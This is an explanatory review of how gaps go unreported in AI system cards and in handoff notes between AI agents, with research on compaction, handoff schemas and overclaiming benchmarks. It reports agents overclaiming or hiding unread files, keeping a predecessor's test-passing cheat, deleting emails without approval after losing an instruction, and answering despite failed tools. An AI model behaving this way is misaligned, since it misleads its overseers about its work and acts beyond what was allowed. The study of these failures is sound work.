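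The argument fails if publishing is expensive, if developers can lie, or if customers don't draw the inference. For AI safety documents, the most doubtful assumption is that customers know the developer has a result. Ronald Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that sellers can hide bad news if buyers think the sellers may have no news.

The same example shows how. Suppose there are many developers, with the three levels of quality equally common, and that half of them never ran the test, regardless of how good their safeguards are. Developers with 90% and 60% still publish. The silent group now consists of the untested half, whose safeguards block 60% on average, and the one sixth of all developers who tested and got 30%. Customers should expect

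(1/2 × 60% + 1/6 × 30%) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 52.5%

from a silent developer. One with a result of 30% is much better off keeping quiet, and customers can't do anything about it even if they reason perfectly. Nor should they assume the worst, because three quarters of the silent developers have nothing to hide.

In this model, developers who had not run the test would gain by saying so in a gap record, because customers would then expect 60% from them instead of 52.5%. Only developers with bad results would stay silent, so if the gap records were honest, customers could again infer bad results from silence.

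A developer's statement that it never ran a test works only if customers can believe it. A developer with a poor result, such as 30%, would also like to make that claim, and outsiders would find the lie hard to detect. Auditors who can inspect test logs could catch it, and legal penalties for false statements would make lying riskier.

### How people respond to silence in experiments

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the original argument in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each round, one participant, the sender, received a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. Another participant, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was, and senders earned more the higher the guess was.

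In theory, senders should hide only 1s, and receivers should respond to silence by guessing 1. In practice, senders revealed high numbers but often withheld low ones, not only 1s. Receivers were suspicious of silence but still guessed too high on average, so senders with low numbers benefited from staying silent. The senders seem to have understood this, since their predictions of what receivers would do were accurate on average.

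Receivers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing. Buyers of AI systems rarely get that feedback, because they seldom find out what an unpublished test showed. The receivers also knew that the sender had a number, whereas a deployer reading a system card has to consider that the developer may not have run the test. A mild reaction to silence may therefore be reasonable.

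Shoppers behave similarly outside the laboratory. Alan Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*. Before American law required nutrition labels, the makers of low-fat dressings labelled them voluntarily, while many makers of fattier ones did not. When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost sales. Shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, or the labels would not have put them off.

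Developers can also obscure a bad result while disclosing it. In *Complex Disclosure* (2022), Jin, Luca and Martin required senders to tell the truth but let them present the number as a long sum for the receiver to work out. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time, and receivers made systematic mistakes that favoured the senders.

Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 recent model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or around two hours' reading each. Different companies ran different tests, or the same test under different conditions, so even a patient reader would struggle to compare the documents and notice what one of them lacked, whether or not the developer left it out on purpose.

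Campsie and colleagues responded by condensing each document to the size of a trading card. Their website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, lets visitors compare 28 models and look for gaps in what the developers reported. But a summary this short has to omit nearly everything, so a visitor who finds something missing still has to check whether it is in the original document.

### Gaps that readers don't notice

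The unraveling argument assumes that readers know something is missing. Psychologists have found that they often don't, a tendency known as omission neglect. In *The Role of Prior Knowledge and Missing Information in Multiattribute Evaluation*, David Sanbonmatsu, Frank Kardes and Paul Herr (1992) gave people product descriptions that left out important features. People who knew little about such products formed strong opinions from the few features they saw. Those who knew more, or whose attention the researchers drew to the missing information, judged more moderately.

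This tendency to overlook missing results is a different mistake from the one in the experiment by Jin and colleagues. Those receivers could hardly overlook the missing number, since its absence was all they had to base their guess on. A system card contains hundreds of results, and nothing on the page marks where another should have been.

The remedies differ too. Readers who notice a gap but are too trusting need to learn what kind of information is usually withheld. For readers who don't notice it, a plain statement that the information is missing may be enough. *Debiasing Omission Neglect* (Kardes and colleagues, 2006) found that people became more sensitive to missing information when they thought about their own criteria before reading the description. A deployer could do the same by writing down which risks matter to its business before opening the system card.

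Reuel and colleagues use the first kind of remedy. For non-specialists, their system turns an empty field into a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." They based the system partly on interviews with about a dozen evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. Reactions were generally positive, and one policy specialist was impressed by how much time it saved. It is still unknown whether readers make better decisions with it.

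### Do experts do better?

Most of these experiments used students or ordinary consumers, whereas people who study system cards for a living know roughly which tests to expect. The 1992 result suggests that this knowledge helps readers notice omissions. Some readers of AI safety reports have done so. Reed and colleagues noticed the missing human comparison in Google's report, and Mowshowitz noticed the missing threshold score in Anthropic's. Nobody knows how many other gaps went unnoticed, because we only have examples that somebody spotted and wrote about.

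An older experiment is less reassuring. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. The last category was "all other problems", and people who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures in it. Other participants saw a version without three of the main branches, such as the ignition system. They should have moved those failures to "all other problems", raising it to about 47%, but they raised it only to about 14%. Experienced car mechanics also failed to allow for most of what was missing, even though they knew that ignition systems break.

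A system card's list of risks is much like that diagram. An expert who reads thorough chapters on biology, cybersecurity and loss of control may not think to ask about a risk that has no chapter, even if she would have named it immediately when asked to list the risks herself. Expertise therefore gives some protection against omission neglect, but probably not enough without a separate list to check against.

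Expert readers have advantages that the experiments removed. They can spend days on a document, discuss it with colleagues and write to the developer. A regulator or a large customer can refuse to proceed until it gets an answer. The poor response to Staufer and colleagues suggests that academics asking the same questions are less likely to get answers.

There is little direct evidence on how readers respond to AI documentation. Liang and colleagues added detailed model cards to 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had sparse cards or none, and weekly downloads rose moderately. This suggests that users respond to documentation, but it is little evidence of how they respond to a gap in it. No published experiment seems to have had deployers or safety specialists read the same system card with and without a gap record and then decide whether to release a product.

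Researchers could run such an experiment fairly easily by taking a real system card and writing four versions of one passage: a good result, a bad result, a statement that nobody ran the test, and no mention of the subject. If readers of the version with no mention were as willing to release the system as readers of the good result, they would be either overlooking the gap or trusting the developer too much. Asking them afterwards which tests were missing would help show whether they had noticed the gap.

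## What handoff notes between agents contain, and what they change

An AI agent that takes over a task usually has the instructions, the files as the last agent left them, and some kind of note. The files won't show that a test was never run, so the successor will learn this only if the previous agent recorded it. In experiments from 2026, notes saved successors a lot of work but did less to help them finish the task. Successors also often built on mistakes they inherited.

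### When agents hand off

| Occasion | What the next agent receives |
|---|---|
| A new session continues a long task | The files and any notes that the last session saved |
| The context window fills up (compaction) | A summary of the work so far |
| One specialist agent passes the job to another | A message or a package of information, depending on the system |
| A coordinator delegates to a subagent | Instructions or, in some systems, a copy of the coordinator's whole context |
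| The subagent reports back | Usually just its final message |
| Software switches to another model in the middle of a task | The whole session so far |

The last case can happen when a task looks easy enough for a cheaper model, as *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) explains.

Compaction can make handoffs very frequent. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agent software usually triggers compaction when the context window is 90–95% full. In experiments with a lower limit, 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 averaged 15 summaries per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five. The same model continues after each summary, but it remembers no more of the earlier work than a new agent given the same summary would.

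### How a summary loses a gap

Suppose the agent reviewing the payments program has to compact its context partway through. The details are again invented.

1. The agent reads the invoicing code and tries to run its tests. The test database is offline, so the command fails. The agent decides to try again later and moves on.
2. The context window fills up, and the software tells the agent to summarise its progress.
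3. The agent writes: "Invoicing code reviewed, no problems found. Next: refunds." This is true.
4. The software replaces the transcript with the summary. The error message was the only sign that the tests had not run, and the agent can no longer see it.
5. The agent reviews the refund code and the window fills up again. The agent now writes: "Invoicing and refunds reviewed, no problems found."
6. The final work report repeats this, and the developer has no reason to ask about the invoicing tests.

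*KVMem* (2026) explains that, in general, a summary discards information, so two different histories can produce the same summary. Here, the agent might have written the same sentence if the invoicing tests had passed, so after step 4 nobody can tell from the summary whether they did.

The usual instructions for writing summaries don't prevent this. The prompt in *RECAP* (2026), a project that trains agents to work with compaction, tells the agent to cover its progress and decisions, important context, the remaining steps and any critical data. The default prompt that Salle and colleagues used is similar, and adds the user's key requests and preferences. Neither prompt tells the agent to list what it skipped or couldn't test. An agent that still plans to run the invoicing tests may include them in the remaining steps, but one that has forgotten them or considers the review finished will not.

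The closest measurements concern users' instructions, which summaries also lose. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until the user said so. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had lost the instruction. In a larger set of tests, mostly with open models, summaries kept an average of 17% of such instructions. When a separate step extracted the instructions and attached them to the summary, over 90% survived. Developers could protect gap records the same way, by storing them in a list that the summariser can't shorten.

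More capable models lose instructions too. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, although the prompt told the agent to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

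In real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 6.2% of users' requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. They attribute the difference to the agent being able to reread its files to find out what it is building, whereas the rules exist only in the conversation. If they are right, some gaps should also be easier to lose than others. A successor may rediscover a missing function by reading the code, but the fact that a test never ran is as easy to lose as a rule.

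In the same study, earlier and more frequent compaction made no measurable difference to task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, again probably because most of the progress was in files. More drastic summaries do more damage. When *CompAct-Bench* (2026) cut the context to a tenth of its length on tasks that the agent had reliably solved before, the agent failed a substantial share of them, even with summaries by the strongest models.

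### Summaries of summaries

In step 5 of the example, the agent wrote its second summary partly from the first. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* measured how much this hurts performance in 56 small text games with hidden rules. Eight agents took turns playing a game once each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters. For comparison, a single agent played the same game eight times and remembered everything. After eight plays, the chain of agents had got about as far as the single agent had after four, or after fewer than four for two of the six models. The limit on note length was not the main obstacle, because the designers had fitted the complete rules of every game into 300 characters.

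Notes of the same length were much better when the writer could read the logs of all the earlier games. On the ten games where each model had lost the most, these notes recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 40% for a weaker model.

The study also tested a note format with a place for gaps, a ledger in which GPT-6.1 Sol had to record what it had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what was still open. The ledger didn't help. With 300 characters, successors scored 1.57 out of 5 after ledgers and 1.65 after ordinary notes. With 600 characters, they scored 1.95 and 2.48. These results are discouraging for efforts to fix handoffs with a better template, but the agents in these games mostly didn't know what they were missing. A ledger may work better for a known gap, such as a test that failed to start.

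A developer can keep the full logs and give them to whichever agent writes the next summary. Saving them may not be enough. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it, scores did not improve. The agent could ignore the file, and on these tasks it could already recover most of what it needed from its own work.

### A list that starts with everything failing

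Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares agents on long projects to engineers working in shifts, where each new engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. (A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent.) Among the failures the article describes, later agents saw that a lot had already been built and declared the project finished, and agents marked features as complete without testing them from end to end.

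Anthropic's solution was to write down all the unfinished work at the start. An initialiser agent turns the user's request into a detailed feature list and sets up a progress file and a Git repository, which stores every version of the code. The list for a copy of the claude.ai website had more than 200 features. Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer* explains that all of them were first marked as failing. Later sessions work on one feature at a time, and a flag records whether each feature passes its tests.

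In Anthropic's list, an item that nobody has touched is marked as failing, which avoids the ambiguity of the blank work card that misled the night supervisor in the Flight 2574 case. If an agent forgets to update the list, its successor may retest a working feature, but it won't skip a broken one.

The list covers only the features the initialiser identified, and an agent can still mark a feature as passing after a superficial test. AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, reports that Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite the list in that format.

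In a later version, Anthropic had a second agent test the application, and the two agents agreed on the criteria for finishing each stage before starting it. One stage had 27 criteria. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the stages because they no longer seemed necessary, but kept the second agent, which still helped with the hardest parts. Developers may therefore need to retest their handoff formats with each new model.

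### Schemas with and without a field for unfinished work

Several organisations publish handoff schemas, which list the fields every note should contain. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* recommends four fields: task description, completed work, memory artifacts (saved material from earlier work) and handoff reason. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls for separate "Done" and "Not done" sections. Each completed item needs a file or other artefact to prove it, and the unfinished items go in the order the successor should attempt them.

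The difference matters for the half-finished payments review:

| AWS's fields | The handbook's fields |
|---|---|
| **Task description:** review the payments program before release | **Done:** read files 1–50 (notes in the review log) |
| **Completed work:** read files 1–50, no problems found | **Not done:** read files 51–100, then run the refund tests |
| **Memory artifacts:** review log | |
| **Handoff reason:** session time limit | |

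An agent that receives the AWS note can work out that files 51–100 remain, if it knows there are 100, but not that somebody still has to run the refund tests. The guidance is mainly meant to prevent agents from repeating finished work, and the note's fields suit that purpose. It also recommends giving the schema a version number so that the receiving agent can reject a malformed note. If "not done" were a required field, the receiving agent could reject any note that left it blank, and an agent with no unfinished work to hand over would have to write "nothing".

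Plannotator's *Coding Agent Handoff Template* connects each claim to evidence, such as a test result, so that a reviewer doesn't have to trust the summary. It also covers deviations from the request, risks and the next action.

The handbook includes an easy test for any note. The user starts a clean session with only the note and checks whether the new agent can name the completed work, the open issues and the next check. If the user has to fill in an answer, the note lacks a section. The test serves the same purpose as the last step of I-PASS, in which the incoming doctor sums up what she has heard.

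There is some evidence that structure helps. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave GPT-5.4 739 invented half-finished tasks with different kinds of context. The structured notes listed facts, commitments, earlier actions and remaining work:

| Context | Tasks on which GPT-5.4 met every requirement |
|---|---|
| Prose summary | 42.8% |
| End of the transcript | 44.7% |
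| Structured note | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| The correct state of the task, supplied directly | 85.3% |

The first three were matched for length. The other five models also met every requirement more often with the structured note than with the end of the transcript. But when Li and colleagues also required the correct order status in one field, the structured note did worse for five of the six models, although most of these differences were within the margin of error.

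The bottom two rows are perhaps more informative, because they show that GPT-5.4 often failed to work out where the task stood even with the full history. Stating what remains may therefore help even a successor that could have worked it out from the log.

### The Handoff Debt study

*Handoff Debt* (Dipesh KC and Anjila Budathoki, June 2026) measures how much work a good note saves. Their term "handoff debt" means the extra effort a successor needs because the predecessor's work is hard to understand or continue.

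KC and Budathoki took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in open-source software with tests that determine whether a solution works. An open model, Qwen3.6-27B, started each task. They interrupted it at up to three points: after its first change to the source code, after the first test or build result that followed, and after its first change in response to a failure. All 75 tasks reached the first two points, but only 31 reached the third, which made 181 interruptions.

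At each interruption, a successor received the original task and the half-finished files. It also received either nothing more, the predecessor's raw log, a free-form summary, or a structured note. Three models (Qwen again, Gemma and Devstral) each took over from every interruption under all four conditions, for 2,172 runs in total.

| Successor | Measure | Files only | Raw log | Summary | Structured note |
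|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Solved | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| | Median events | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| Gemma | Solved | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| | Median events | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| Devstral | Solved | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |
| | Median events | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |

Context of any kind cut the median number of events (model actions or tool results) by 20–59% and the number of prompt tokens by 42–63%. These figures exclude the work of writing the notes. The raw log saved the most events, but it made the first prompt about nine times as long as a note did, and on longer tasks it might not fit in the context window.

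The gains in solved tasks were smaller. The raw log produced a statistically significant improvement with all three successors, but the written notes did so only with Devstral. The study made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so the narrowly significant results, including those for the raw log with Qwen and Gemma, could be partly due to chance.

Much of Devstral's improvement came from leaving finished work alone. At 61 of the 181 interruptions, the predecessor's code already passed the official tests. Devstral ended up with failing code in 14 of these cases when it had only the files, but in just one when it also had a summary. This difference accounts for 13 of the 17 extra tasks that Devstral solved with summaries, so knowing what was complete helped it more than knowing what was missing.

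The 110 interruptions where the work was unfinished are the better test of a gap record:

| Successor | Files only | Raw log | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 23.6% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 26.4% |
| Gemma | 17.3% | 23.6% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Devstral | 13.6% | 24.5% | 16.4% | 20.9% |

With the structured note, Devstral completed eight more of the 110 tasks than it did with the files alone, Qwen completed three more, and Gemma completed one fewer. Most tasks remained unsolved whatever the successor received, presumably because they were too hard for these models.

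Notes should help most after a failed test, because the files don't show which test failed or why the predecessor made its last change. At the 31 interruptions that followed a failed test, the structured note raised the share of solved tasks from 35.5% to 45.2% for Qwen and from 19.4% to 35.5% for Devstral, but the share stayed at 38.7% for Gemma. One task changes the share by about three percentage points, so these figures are only suggestive.

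### What the structured note contained

The note had 14 fields. Software filled in half of them from the logs and files, and the predecessor's model wrote the rest.

| Filled in by software | Written by the model |
|---|---|
| Whether and how the repository had changed | Its understanding of the problem |
| Changed source files | Work completed |
| Other files left behind | Evidence observed |
| Test outcome after the latest change | Failures and error messages |
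| Latest test command | Remaining uncertainty |
| Evidence from the latest test | Notes on what to undo |
| Whether the task still needed work | Recommended next action |

The division is sensible because a model might write that the tests pass when it never ran them, while software that copies the last test command and its result from the log won't make that mistake. No field specifically covers what the predecessor left untested. "Remaining uncertainty" comes closest, and in the paper's shortened example it contains a usable record of a gap: the predecessor does not know whether its change preserves existing behaviour.

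KC and Budathoki compared whole formats, so their results don't isolate the effect of the uncertainty field. That would require giving successors the same note with and without the field. They also didn't plant false claims in any notes, so they couldn't measure how much harm a false note does. Sun and colleagues found that restoring a stop label prevented forbidden actions. Their experiment is closer to a test of a single field, but it concerned an explicit prohibition rather than an ordinary gap.

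### Why successors should treat notes as evidence

KC and Budathoki told every successor to treat the handoff as "historical notes from the previous agent, not ground truth". The successor had to take its requirements from the original task and check important claims against the files. They had good reason, since they read some of the runs and found successors that had trusted a predecessor's interpretation too much and continued down an unproductive path.

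Since every successor received this warning, the study can't show whether it worked. Sun and colleagues did run a comparison, giving agents the same damaged notes with or without an instruction to check for visible authorisation before acting. With the instruction, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. The notes were still damaged, so a later agent without the instruction could make the original mistake.

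Checking a note's claims also takes time, which the note was meant to save. A successor can limit that time by checking only the claims that would do the most harm if they were false, such as a claim that the tests pass.

### Successors that inherit mistakes

A warning to be sceptical of a note is of limited use if the successor has no information that contradicts the note. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, gave subagents a conclusion that the parent agent had since corrected, along with enough evidence to work out the right answer. When the corrected conclusion was also included, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters almost always ignored the outdated one, even when it appeared 32 times. A model with 1.7 billion parameters did worse than if it had inherited nothing.

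When Hu and Ramachandran removed the corrected conclusion, all four models in the main comparison followed the outdated one in 69–97% of cases. These models are very small by current standards, and larger ones may do better. Passing on only the correct conclusion worked best, but the experimenters knew which conclusion was correct, and a real parent agent may not know.

Frontier models also have trouble dealing with another model's misconduct when they take over its work. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, a weaker model first did something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test or writing a false record. A frontier model then took over and had to check the work, repair it and tell the team. Frontier models passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. They failed 56 of the 165 coding takeovers, and in 44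 of those failures the final code still contained the cheat.

The new model often noticed the cheat and pointed out that it was wrong, but kept it anyway. In one task, the earlier model had added a line that returned a wrong answer for one input so that the code would pass a faulty test. The new model may have been reluctant to make a passing test fail. In a small follow-up, showing the new model what had changed had mixed effects. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) describes a similar failure in which some agents acknowledged that they had lost a number they needed, then carried on with an invalid substitute. An accurate record of the gap would not have helped them, since they already knew about it.

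Mistakes can also survive several handoffs. In the chains of game-playing agents, the two strongest models repeated a wrong statement from the previous note 60% and 49% of the time, and corrected it 16% and 20% of the time. Only about one in twenty of the facts graded in late notes were wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the original error and its first visible symptom. By then, the agent that notices the problem may not have access to the log that records the original error.

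*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found that models tended to repeat a wrong conclusion confidently when their memory contained it without the work behind it, but declined to answer when their memory was empty. Keeping the source material instead of the conclusion let them correct the error without making the memory longer, as long as the source was compact and easy to identify. This suggests that a handoff note should record the test command and its output rather than "tests pass".

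Li and colleagues propose following one task through several handoffs and comparing each claim of completion with what the agents did. This would show whether a false claim leads later agents to skip the work, which their study of single handoffs did not test.

Gap records can be false too. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes agents that reported files as "not provided" without ever contacting the other agents that had them. In another failure, one agent wrongly reported that it had no access to something, the rest of the team accepted this, and nobody tried again. An agent that records something as unavailable should therefore include what it tried and the error it received, so that its successor can decide whether to try again.

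## How often AI agents misreport unfinished work

Published rates of AI agents misreporting their work range from under 2% to over 80%, largely because the studies count different things. Researchers have tested agents on tasks where they could check the answer, and have examined logs of developers' real sessions with coding agents.

### How OverclaimBench works

The most direct test is OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues built to study overclaiming. An agent receives a set of files to review and writes a one-page brief. Software works out from the transcript which files the agent looked at, and an LLM judge compares this with what the agent told the user.

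| Scenario | The agent's task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | Identify the main risks in a billing service | 100 | 4, such as an interface that returns full card numbers |
| Infrastructure review | Decide what to fix first in a company's cloud configuration | 100 | 1, a fraud alarm that triggers no action |
| Release check | Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4, such as a batch command that checks permission for the first account only |
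| Proof review | Decide whether a set of mathematical proofs is ready for sign-off | 240 | 3 incorrect proof steps |
| Sprint planning | Choose what a software team must do next | 519 | 3, such as a backup job that reports success while failing |

Nothing in these tasks is broken or missing. Each set of files fits into the context window of every proprietary model in the test, so those agents could have read everything. The prompts put no pressure on the agent to look good. They also ask it to explain how it scoped its review, which gives it an obvious place to record any gaps.

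Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line software, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each review 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three reviews of code, for a total of 1,140 runs.

A file counts as touched if the agent or one of its subagents read at least one unique line of it, including in a page of search results. Seeing the filename in a directory listing isn't enough. The rule is lenient because an agent may sensibly search a file instead of reading it through. It therefore understates how much the agents left unread. They read every unique line in only 19.3% of runs.

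Before running any agents, the researchers also listed the exact lines someone would need to see to identify each defect. They checked that a model shown only the relevant files reported the defect, and that it stopped doing so once they repaired the defect.

### What the agents told the user

In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. When reporting on these incomplete reviews, it overclaimed in 52.8% of cases, omitted the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. Overclaims and omissions together made 80.4% of these reports misleading.

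| Model | Runs with an untouched file | Overclaim | Omission | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
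| Gemini 3.1 Pro (text reviews only) | 100% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |

The last three columns are shares of the incomplete reviews. Grok would look like the most honest model by far if the benchmark counted only overclaims, but it left most of its gaps unmentioned. Opus 5 always either disclosed the gap or claimed to have read everything. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

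Some of the overclaims were extreme. In one proof review, Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full. In a release check, Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 files, wrote that it had read all 221, and added "not a sample". The defect it missed was in one of the 46 files it had skipped. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, so rounding up does not explain most of these claims.

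Omissions are harder to spot because every sentence may be true. In one release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but an agent can compile a file without reading it, and GPT-5.6-terra had never opened 85 of the modules. In a proof review, Gemini wrote that it had "cross-checked" the 240 proofs against the minutes of a seminar, but it had opened only 21 of the proofs.

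Agents that admit to unfinished work can record the gaps well. In one proof review, Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and listed how many came from each folder. It described 113 unread proofs in one folder as "the main gap in what I'm telling you", so a successor would know where to start.

These admissions were so rare that a report in this test that mentioned no gap had at least a 63% chance of having an undisclosed one. That figure comes from the 1,140 runs, in which 622 reports were misleading and 366 followed a review that touched every file.

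Smyth and colleagues had the judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, assess each of the 774 incomplete reviews eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. When the verdicts differed, they were usually divided between overclaim and omission, so the total for misleading reports is more reliable than the count for either category. Repetition can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time, though, and the judge comes from the same company as three of the models it assessed.

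### Missed defects

| Run | Planted defects the agent missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Omission | 42.0% |
| Overclaim | 58.2% |
| Admission | 76.8% |

Agents that overstated which files they had checked missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. The skipped files explain the misses, since an agent can hardly report a defect in a file it never opened, but the false claim removes the reader's reason to look again.

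Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find. An admission still warns the developer that some files remain unread, so these figures don't justify preferring an agent that overclaims.

Even the agents that touched every file missed about a third of the defects. Some had seen only a line or two of the relevant file, but others had seen the faulty text itself. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to sign off, it sometimes restated the bad step in its correct form without mentioning the change, then approved the proof. The bad step was the only one in the file without a justification, yet the model wrote that every step had one. The researchers suggest, as an interpretation, that the model recognised a familiar argument and did not check the version on the page.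 The coverage measure doesn't detect this kind of false claim about checking, because the report is accurate about which files the agent opened.

### Does delegation help?

An agent with too much to read can split the work among subagents. To test whether this leads to better reports, Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with three Claude and three GPT models. The prompt told the agent to delegate substantial parts of the work in half of the runs and not to delegate in the other half.

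| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched (average) | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read (average) | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation clearly improved the reviews. A developer who required it would also have received fewer misleading reports overall, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a review did have a gap, the agent almost never mentioned it. The drop in admissions came from the Claude models, which went from admitting gaps in 35% of incomplete reviews to 12%. The GPT models rarely admitted a gap under either instruction.

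One possible reason is that the parent agents never learned which files their subagents had skipped. The remaining gaps were also smaller and easier to overlook. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations from a greater willingness to mislead. It also compares different sets of reviews, and the ones that stayed incomplete despite delegation, of which Opus 5 had only six, may be unusual.

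Within each family, the more capable models were no more likely than the weaker ones to disclose an incomplete review.

### How far the OverclaimBench results apply

Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios, which they designed to produce the behaviour. They used large sets of files, with nested folders and defects spread over several files, because simpler sets did not reliably produce it. They say the rates should not be applied to agentic tasks in general. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for that model or for Anthropic's models generally.

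These choices affect the 67.9% most. On a job with ten files, an agent would probably open all of them. A request for a one-page security brief also arguably doesn't require opening every file, since an experienced engineer might write a decent brief from a sample of the code. This objection applies less to the 80.4%, which covers only what agents said after skipping something. An engineer who sampled the code should say so when asked about scope. But nobody has shown that the 80.4% holds for smaller jobs.

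Smyth and colleagues plan to share the files only with vetted researchers, to keep the planted defects out of future training data. Others can build similar tests from the description but need approval to repeat this test.

### Progress reports during a task

The software that runs an agent often relies on the agent's own progress signal to decide whether to continue a task. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested how accurate these signals are on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer with problems such as a slow phone connection. The agent had to end each message to the customer with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or finished. Software replayed the conversation to work out the correct label.

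Accuracy depended heavily on the stage of the task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose an acceptable label over 90% of the time before they had changed anything and almost 90% of the time after they had finished, but only 6–12% of the time in between. The newer models Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were right 74–100% of the time in the middle of a task, but only 48–64% of the time at the end. GPT-6 Astra's figures rely on somewhat lenient scoring, because strict scoring rejected the format of all its labels.

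Most of these errors understated progress. When the newer models were wrong about a finished task, they always chose an earlier stage. Among the models that did worst in the middle, 82–90% of the wrong labels there named a stage the agent had already passed, and the rest claimed completion too soon. OverclaimBench, by contrast, found mainly premature claims of completion. Understating progress wastes time, whereas claiming completion too soon leaves the customer's problem unsolved. Some of the errors may come from how the models understood the labels. Some tasks end with a transfer to a human, and an agent could reasonably hesitate to call the customer's problem "finished" at that point.

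Wang and colleagues gave nine models scripted tasks with one step still to do. In one version, they removed the tool for that step and assigned the step to another system. The models then declared the task complete 64.4% of the time, compared with 6.2% in the ordinary version, although the same work remained. Both changes were made together, so it is unclear which mattered more. The models' own part of the job was over, but anyone who reads "completed" will assume that nothing is left to do, and the other system may never receive the step.

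### Tasks that the agent cannot finish

OverclaimBench measures what agents say about work they could have done. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks, each with an obstacle that prevented them from honestly following the instructions to the end.

| Obstacle | What the agent did without telling the user | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file fails | Answered anyway | 62.5% |
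| The file lacks the necessary information | Gave a definite answer | 76.4% |
| The requested file won't open, but a similar one will | Answered from the similar file | 53.6% |
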